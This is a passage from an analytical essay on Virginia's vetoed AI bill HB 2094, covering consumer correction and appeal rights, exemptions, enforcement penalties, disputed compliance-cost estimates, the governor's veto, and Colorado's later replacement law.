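The broad reading fits the sentence's opening, under which "the deployer shall provide" the opportunity, with no exception for small firms. It also fits the instruction to construe consumer rights broadly. But the drafting history supports the narrow reading. The bill as introduced had a free-standing right to correct data. The January 27 draft tied that right to the Act's one clause on correction, and the final version refers to the whole Act, including its thresholds and exemptions. I think a court would have been somewhat more likely to adopt the narrow reading, though it could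 reasonably have chosen the broad one.

The Act's exemptions also matter for larger deployers. It does not apply to nonprofits, colleges, health organizations covered by HIPAA, or financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. It also exempts data about job applicants that a business uses in that context. On the narrow reading, the right to correct would therefore not have applied to many of the decisions the bill listed as important, including most decisions about jobs.

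Even a very large landlord might have been exempt, because the Act does not cover the use of consumer reports to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates and authorizes it, and tenant-screening reports are consumer reports. The Act also does not treat public records held by the government as personal data, as the Virginia Attorney General's Office confirms in its summary, *The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*. Ana could repeat her argument about the false link, but an applicant whose own eviction record contained a clerical error would probably have to ask the court to correct it.

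Where the right does apply, the process is slow. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-577. Personal data rights; consumers* gives a business 45 days to respond and allows one extension of 45 more. If the business refuses, the person can appeal to the same business, which has another 60 days to answer. This could take 150 days, not counting the time Ana needs to write her appeal, and someone else would have rented the apartment long before then.

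HB 2094 also did not require the landlord to run the tool again after correcting the data. Ana could have had the judgment removed from her file, but she would have needed to appeal to get a new decision.

One right in the privacy law might have helped Ana earlier. People can opt out of profiling (automated processing to evaluate or predict things about them) when a business uses it for decisions such as whether to provide housing. HB 2094 did not extend that right to deployers outside the privacy law or require deployers to mention it in their notices. Ana would have learned from the bill's notice that software was about to evaluate her, but she would not have been given a way to decline.

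### Appeal and human review

The bill required appeals to allow for human review "if technically reasonable and practicable". This landlord plainly meets that condition, because the office manager can open Ana's file, compare the date of birth on the judgment with hers, and overturn the refusal in a few minutes. If 60 of the 300 rejected applicants appealed and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 30 hours a year.

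Both January versions had a different condition, "if technically feasible". A person can almost always read a file, so few deployers could have refused human review on that ground. The final wording gives them more room to refuse. A lender with tens of thousands of refused applications might argue that reviewing them is possible but not practicable. The word "technically" suggests that the exception is about the technology and not staff costs, but the bill doesn't settle the point. Without human review, an appeal may achieve very little, because running the same model again on an unchanged file will usually produce the same score.

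The bill also omits most of what makes an appeal useful. It sets no deadline, and it does not require the reviewer to explain the result or to have authority to overturn the tool's decision. The landlord does not have to hold the apartment during the appeal. An honest landlord would do all this anyway, but a less honest one could have the manager confirm the tool's refusals in a weekly batch and claim to have complied.

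The other exception applies if an appeal "is not in the best interest of the consumer", including when delay might endanger the person's life or safety. Consumer Reports objected that consumers can judge their own interests better than companies can, and that anyone an appeal would hurt can choose not to file one. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America also asked senators to remove the exception.

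They were right, because the text gives danger to life only as an example. A landlord could claim that a quick, final refusal is in Ana's best interest because it lets her look elsewhere. I doubt a court would accept that, but most refusals would never reach a court. Emergencies hardly needed the exception, because another part of the bill already preserved a deployer's ability to take immediate steps to protect life or physical safety. The bill also required a deployer to prove that it qualified for an exemption, but that rule covered only a separate section of exemptions, so it does not clearly apply here.

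### What the deployer could withhold

The bill would have let deployers withhold trade secrets, information that might create a security risk if released, and other confidential or proprietary information protected by state or federal law. A trade secret had to have economic value because others did not know it, and its owner had to make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The exact weight that the vendor's model gives to an eviction might qualify, but the fact that an eviction judgment led to Ana's refusal would not.

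A deployer that withheld or redacted something under an exemption had to notify "the subject of disclosure", presumably the person entitled to the information, and give the basis for doing so. The landlord might add to its letter that it left out the scoring formula because the vendor treats the formula as a trade secret. Ana would then at least know that a formula existed and that the landlord had withheld it. The rule helps less when the landlord has no information to withhold because the vendor never shared it. This rule was not in the bill as introduced.

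Consumer Reports wanted to delete the category of "other confidential or proprietary information", which it considered ill defined. The January 27 draft had no further limit on that category, but the February 12 draft, dated one day after the letter, limited it to information "protected under state or federal law". This was an improvement because a company could no longer create an exemption just by labeling a document "confidential".

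Companies could also withhold trade secrets from the attorney general during an investigation, as long as they gave that as the reason. Consumer Reports pointed out that the attorney general's office is not a competitor. Secrecy is much harder to justify there than in a letter to an applicant, particularly because the bill already exempted material given to that office from public records requests.

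### What federal law already required

Ana would have received a notice even without HB 2094. According to US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance for landlords, the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers tenant background reports, including a screening company's risk score or recommendation. A landlord that rejects someone even partly because of such a report must name the company that supplied it and tell the applicant about their rights to get a free copy within 60 days and to dispute errors. If the landlord used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

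The federal notice does not have to include the landlord's own reasons. It would lead Ana to the screening company, where she could get her report and find the judgment. HB 2094 would have required the landlord to tell her directly that the judgment was the reason and to give her a way to ask for reconsideration. But the federal dispute process has one advantage over correcting the landlord's file, because it goes to the company that supplied the error, which might otherwise send the same false record to the next landlord.

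The Equal Credit Opportunity Act comes closer to the bill's statement of reasons, but it covers applications for credit. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. The reasons must match the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the person. According to the CFPB's commentary, "length of residence" is a specific enough reason. HB 2094 would have required deployers to disclose more about the software's role and the sources of the data.

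In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on notices giving reasons for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, as listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not repeal the underlying duty to give reasons.

| | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Adverse action based even partly on a consumer report | Adverse action on credit | Adverse decision by high-risk AI using data the person did not supply directly |
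| Decision-maker's own reasons | Not required | Required, at least on request | Required, with the AI's role and the data sources |
| Correcting errors | Dispute with the reporting company | Not part of the notice | Through the deployer, under the Consumer Data Protection Act |
| Appeal to the decision-maker | Not required | Not required | Required, with exceptions |

The federal credit law also has no equivalent of the condition that excluded Ben. If a lender had refused him a loan because of the income on his form, he would have been entitled to know that reason, but HB 2094 would not have given him the same right when he applied for a home.

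## Enforcement, the dispute over cost, the veto and what followed

Only Virginia's attorney general could have enforced HB 2094. A rejected applicant could have complained to that office but could not have sued under the bill. Opponents still expected the duties to cost businesses a great deal, and Governor Youngkin cited the burden on business as a main reason for his veto.

### Investigations and penalties

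If the attorney general had reasonable cause to believe that a business was violating the act, the office could have issued a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over information before any lawsuit. It could also have required a deployer to produce its risk management policy, impact assessments and records, but only if they were relevant to an investigation, so it could not have demanded assessments from every landlord in Virginia just to check who had written one.

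Most cases would probably have started with a complaint, but Ana would have had little to base one on if her landlord had sent neither notice nor reasons. Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted that Colorado's 2024 law required deployers to tell the attorney general when they discovered that a system was discriminating. HB 2094 had no such requirement. According to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), the attorney general's office expected to need at least two more lawyers and a senior paralegal or investigator, at $425,475 a year, to handle every developer and deployer in the state.

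A court could have ordered the landlord to stop the violation and imposed a civil penalty of up to $1,000, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the violation was willful. The landlord would also have owed reasonable attorney fees, expenses and costs. Andrews gave $1,000 as the minimum for any violation, but the enrolled text from the Virginia General Assembly sets that minimum only for willful ones. The penalties would have gone to Virginia's Literary Fund, which supports public schools, not to the applicants.

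Suppose the landlord sends all 300 refusals in a year without a statement of reasons, and every refusal rests on records that the applicant did not supply. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation:

| How the court counts | Not willful | Willful |
|---|---|---|
| One violation per applicant | Up to $300,000 | $300,000 to $3 million |
| One violation for the whole practice | Up to $1,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 |

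The bill provides only that each violation "shall constitute a separate violation", which doesn't settle how to count them. Counting by applicant makes more sense, because the deployer owes the statement to each consumer separately. Even then, $300,000 is the maximum, and a court could have set the penalty at $50 per applicant, or $15,000 in all, if the landlord had made an honest mistake. There would also be fewer violations if some applicants were like Ben, who had no right to reasons because the landlord rejected him on figures Ben had provided. With 60 such applicants, the maximum would be $240,000, or $2.4 million if the violations were willful.

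### Forty-five days to fix a violation

The landlord might have avoided a penalty if it had discovered the missing statements itself. It would have had a defense if it fixed the violation within 45 days, notified the attorney general, gave evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and was "otherwise in compliance" with the act. Because of that last condition, a landlord that sent all 300 letters on time could still have lost the defense because of a gap in its impact assessment.

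If the attorney general found the violation first, the office had to consult the landlord about whether it could be cured before suing. The Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025) reported that violators would have 45 days to correct any problems, but the bill let the attorney general decide whether to allow that time. In deciding, the office had to consider the number of violations, the likely injury to the public, whether human or technical error was to blame, and the size of the business.

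A chance to cure violations works better for missing documents than for decisions already made. The landlord could finish a missing assessment within 45 days and mostly correct the failure, but a late explanation would not get Ana the apartment. The bill did not specify whether a late explanation would count as a cure, or whether the landlord would also have to offer Ana a new review or the next vacancy.

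### The evidence from New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence on whether businesses obey rules like these. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test each tool every year for bias by race and sex. They must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

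For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that their tool fell outside the definition. Employers make that judgment themselves, so an outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the law required one.

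The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reported that the audit criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, cites the audit's finding that the city identified one problem in a review of 32 companies, where the state's auditors found 17. The city had received only two complaints. An agency that relies on so few complaints will miss most violations, and Virginia's three-person team would have had the same difficulty.

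The comparison with HB 2094 is imperfect because New York's law covers only hiring and promotion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law also requires nothing of an employer whose audit finds a disparity. HB 2094 included a duty of care, and its penalties could have added up to far more than $500 for a landlord with hundreds of applicants. But New York employers must publish their audit results, while Virginia deployers could have kept their assessments private, so students could not have run the same check in Virginia.

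The New York evidence is therefore a reason to expect weak compliance in Virginia, especially because deployers would also have decided for themselves whether the bill covered them. It is weaker evidence about large companies with legal departments, which might have complied to avoid a penalty for every applicant.

### Where the cost figures came from

Opponents and law firms circulated three estimates of what HB 2094 would cost. The largest was $290 million, from Chamber of Progress, a coalition backed by dozens of tech companies. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, cited the figure in a Cardinal News op-ed urging a veto, and added that each model update would bring further costs. CIO Dive dated the analysis to February 2025. Neither article explains how many businesses the estimate covers, what each would spend, or whether the cost is annual. The articles also differ on who would pay.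 Kovacevich wrote of Virginia's "AI stakeholders", while CIO Dive referred to its "AI innovators", a term that would leave out most landlords.

Law firms reported a much smaller number. National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) attributed an estimate of "nearly $30 million" in costs for AI developers to unnamed "industry analysts". National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), published the same day, stated the figure as fact directly after describing the veto message. Readers could easily attribute it to the governor, but the message contains no cost figure. The smaller number may come from a dropped zero, which would turn $290 million into $29 million, but this is only a guess.

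The third estimate, for individual firms, came from the Virginia Institute for Public Policy's *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025), a press release of January 29. It put the cost at $10,000 to $500,000 a year for small businesses and possibly more than $10 million for large ones. The release gave no source or method for these numbers, and it concerned an earlier draft of the bill, which would have required the public web pages that legislators later removed. The top of the small-business range is fifty times the bottom, so the estimate is of very little use to the landlord in setting a budget.

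California provides a better benchmark because economists there published their assumptions. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, summarized their official estimates for two sets of rules under the state's privacy law:

- Risk assessments would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business in the first year.
- Notices and opt-outs for automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or about $21,900 to $32,800.

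Together, these costs come to about $29,000 to $40,000 per business in the first year, and 15% to 30% of that in later years. For a landlord with 1,000 applicants, the first-year cost would be $29 to $40 per application. The vendor might do much of the programming and spread the cost over all its customers. But the estimate is for California's rules, which include a right to opt out that HB 2094 did not create, and it does not cover HB 2094's appeals.

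Rinehart thinks the official estimates are too low, partly because small businesses may have to hire consultants. At $148 an hour, the 120 hours estimated for the first year of risk assessments would alone cost $17,760. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and two projected 400 to 580. The point about consultants is reasonable, but the chatbots' answers are much weaker evidence because Rinehart did not check them against what any business had spent.

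At California's official rates, $290 million would pay for the first year of compliance at roughly 7,300 to 10,100 businesses. That many is conceivable if Chamber of Progress counted ordinary deployers such as landlords and lenders, but much harder to believe if it counted only companies that build AI.

A later study of Colorado's law explains its method but has a similar weakness. The Common Sense Institute's *The Economic Impact of Colorado’s AI Policy* (2025) projected that health care alone would lose more than 13,300 jobs in 2030. The institute assumed that regulation would raise the industry's operating costs by 1% and used an economic model to estimate the effects. The model provides no evidence that the law would cause a 1% increase.

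### The objections and the replies

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged Youngkin to veto the bill in a letter dated February 19, the day before the House gave its final approval. It argued that lawmakers should rely on existing laws and add new rules only for harms those laws do not cover. It also argued that the General Assembly had not checked what Virginia law already covered or how the bill would affect small businesses.

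The complaint about missing analysis was fair. The state's fiscal statement estimated only the cost of enforcement, and the bill didn't exempt deployers for being small. But the Chamber overstated how many small firms the bill would reach. It cited a finding that 98% of small businesses use tools that are AI-enabled in some way, though most of those tools don't decide who gets a home or a loan.

The next day, the R Street Institute, a think tank, made a broader case against the bill in its *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025). It compared the bill to European regulation, which it blamed for destroying competition and investment. It also argued that existing civil rights and consumer laws could deal with algorithmic discrimination, and that the bill treated innovators as guilty until proven innocent of speculative harms. *After the Virginia AI Bill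 Was Vetoed, What's Next*, from the think tank CSIS, compared the bill with the EU's AI Act and found that the differences far outweighed the similarities.

Under its enrolled text, the bill created no private right to sue, so R Street's further warning that it failed to limit frivolous lawsuits was mostly wrong. A stronger objection is that the documents the bill required could become evidence in lawsuits brought under other laws. If the landlord admitted in an impact assessment that eviction records may disfavor some ethnic groups, a rejected applicant who brought a fair housing claim could ask for that document, and the bill did not clearly protect it in private lawsuits. A landlord worried about this might write as little as possible.

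The argument from existing law is stronger against some duties than others. HB 2094 covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, so its duty of care added little to what businesses were forbidden to do. But a ban on discrimination doesn't require a business to tell Ana that software rejected her, or to let her challenge a mistake unrelated to her race or sex. The federal notice about her screening report would have filled only part of that gap.

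Some businesses came to support the bill. Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told a legislative committee they supported the amended version, according to Andrews. Maldonado had said she was open to further changes.

### The veto

In *Governor's Veto* (2025), Virginia Governor Youngkin called HB 2094 a "burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework". He argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers. He said the bill's "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry and would burden startups and small firms without large legal departments the most. He expected Virginia to lose jobs, investment and access to new technology under the bill.

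The message also pointed to Executive Order 30, which Youngkin had issued in 2024 to set safeguards for AI in state government. The order was a poor substitute for the bill because it applied to state agencies and, through their contracts, to their suppliers, whereas HB 2094 was about private businesses. The order did not bind a landlord that sold nothing to the state, for example. The Washington Examiner quoted another objection from Maldonado, who wanted rules "that don't expire depending on who's in office".

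The concern about small firms was more persuasive, but it did not require a veto. Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments, as IAPP noted. An amendment could have exempted small deployers from the impact assessment while still requiring them to give reasons. This would not have satisfied a governor who thought existing law was enough.

Maldonado said she was disappointed by the veto, but consumer groups that had criticized the bill's narrow scope were less disappointed. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) described the bill as "almost meaningless in practice", and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports urged legislators to set "their sights higher".

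### After the veto

More ambitious goals did not produce a stronger law in the states closest to passing one. Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) reported that a Texas Republican had already replaced a bill modeled on Colorado's with one mainly about government use of AI. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, blamed short sessions and budget crises for that year's failures and did not think "the sands are shifting".

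Shortly before the veto, Maldonado said she was prepared to reintroduce the bill in 2026, arguing that Virginia had seen with social media what happens when lawmakers fall behind. She later planned a narrower version that covered only health care, which would not have helped Ana or Ben. Legislators shelved most of the AI bills in the 2026 session because of a threat to federal funding.

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. It was tougher than HB 2094, with fines of $20,000 per violation, according to S&P Global. If each of the landlord's 300 missing statements had counted as a separate violation, the fines would have come to $6 million. Lawmakers delayed the law's February 2026 start, then replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026. The new law dropped the duty of care, risk management programs and impact assessments but kept notice, explanation, correction and human review.

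This split follows the strongest part of the business case. Colorado removed the duties that required the most paperwork before a system could be used, and kept those that give people information existing law often doesn't. This makes patterns across decisions harder to find. Ana can learn from an explanation that the landlord used another woman's eviction record, but not whether the tool refuses one ethnic group more often than another. Without a required assessment, the landlord may never check for that.
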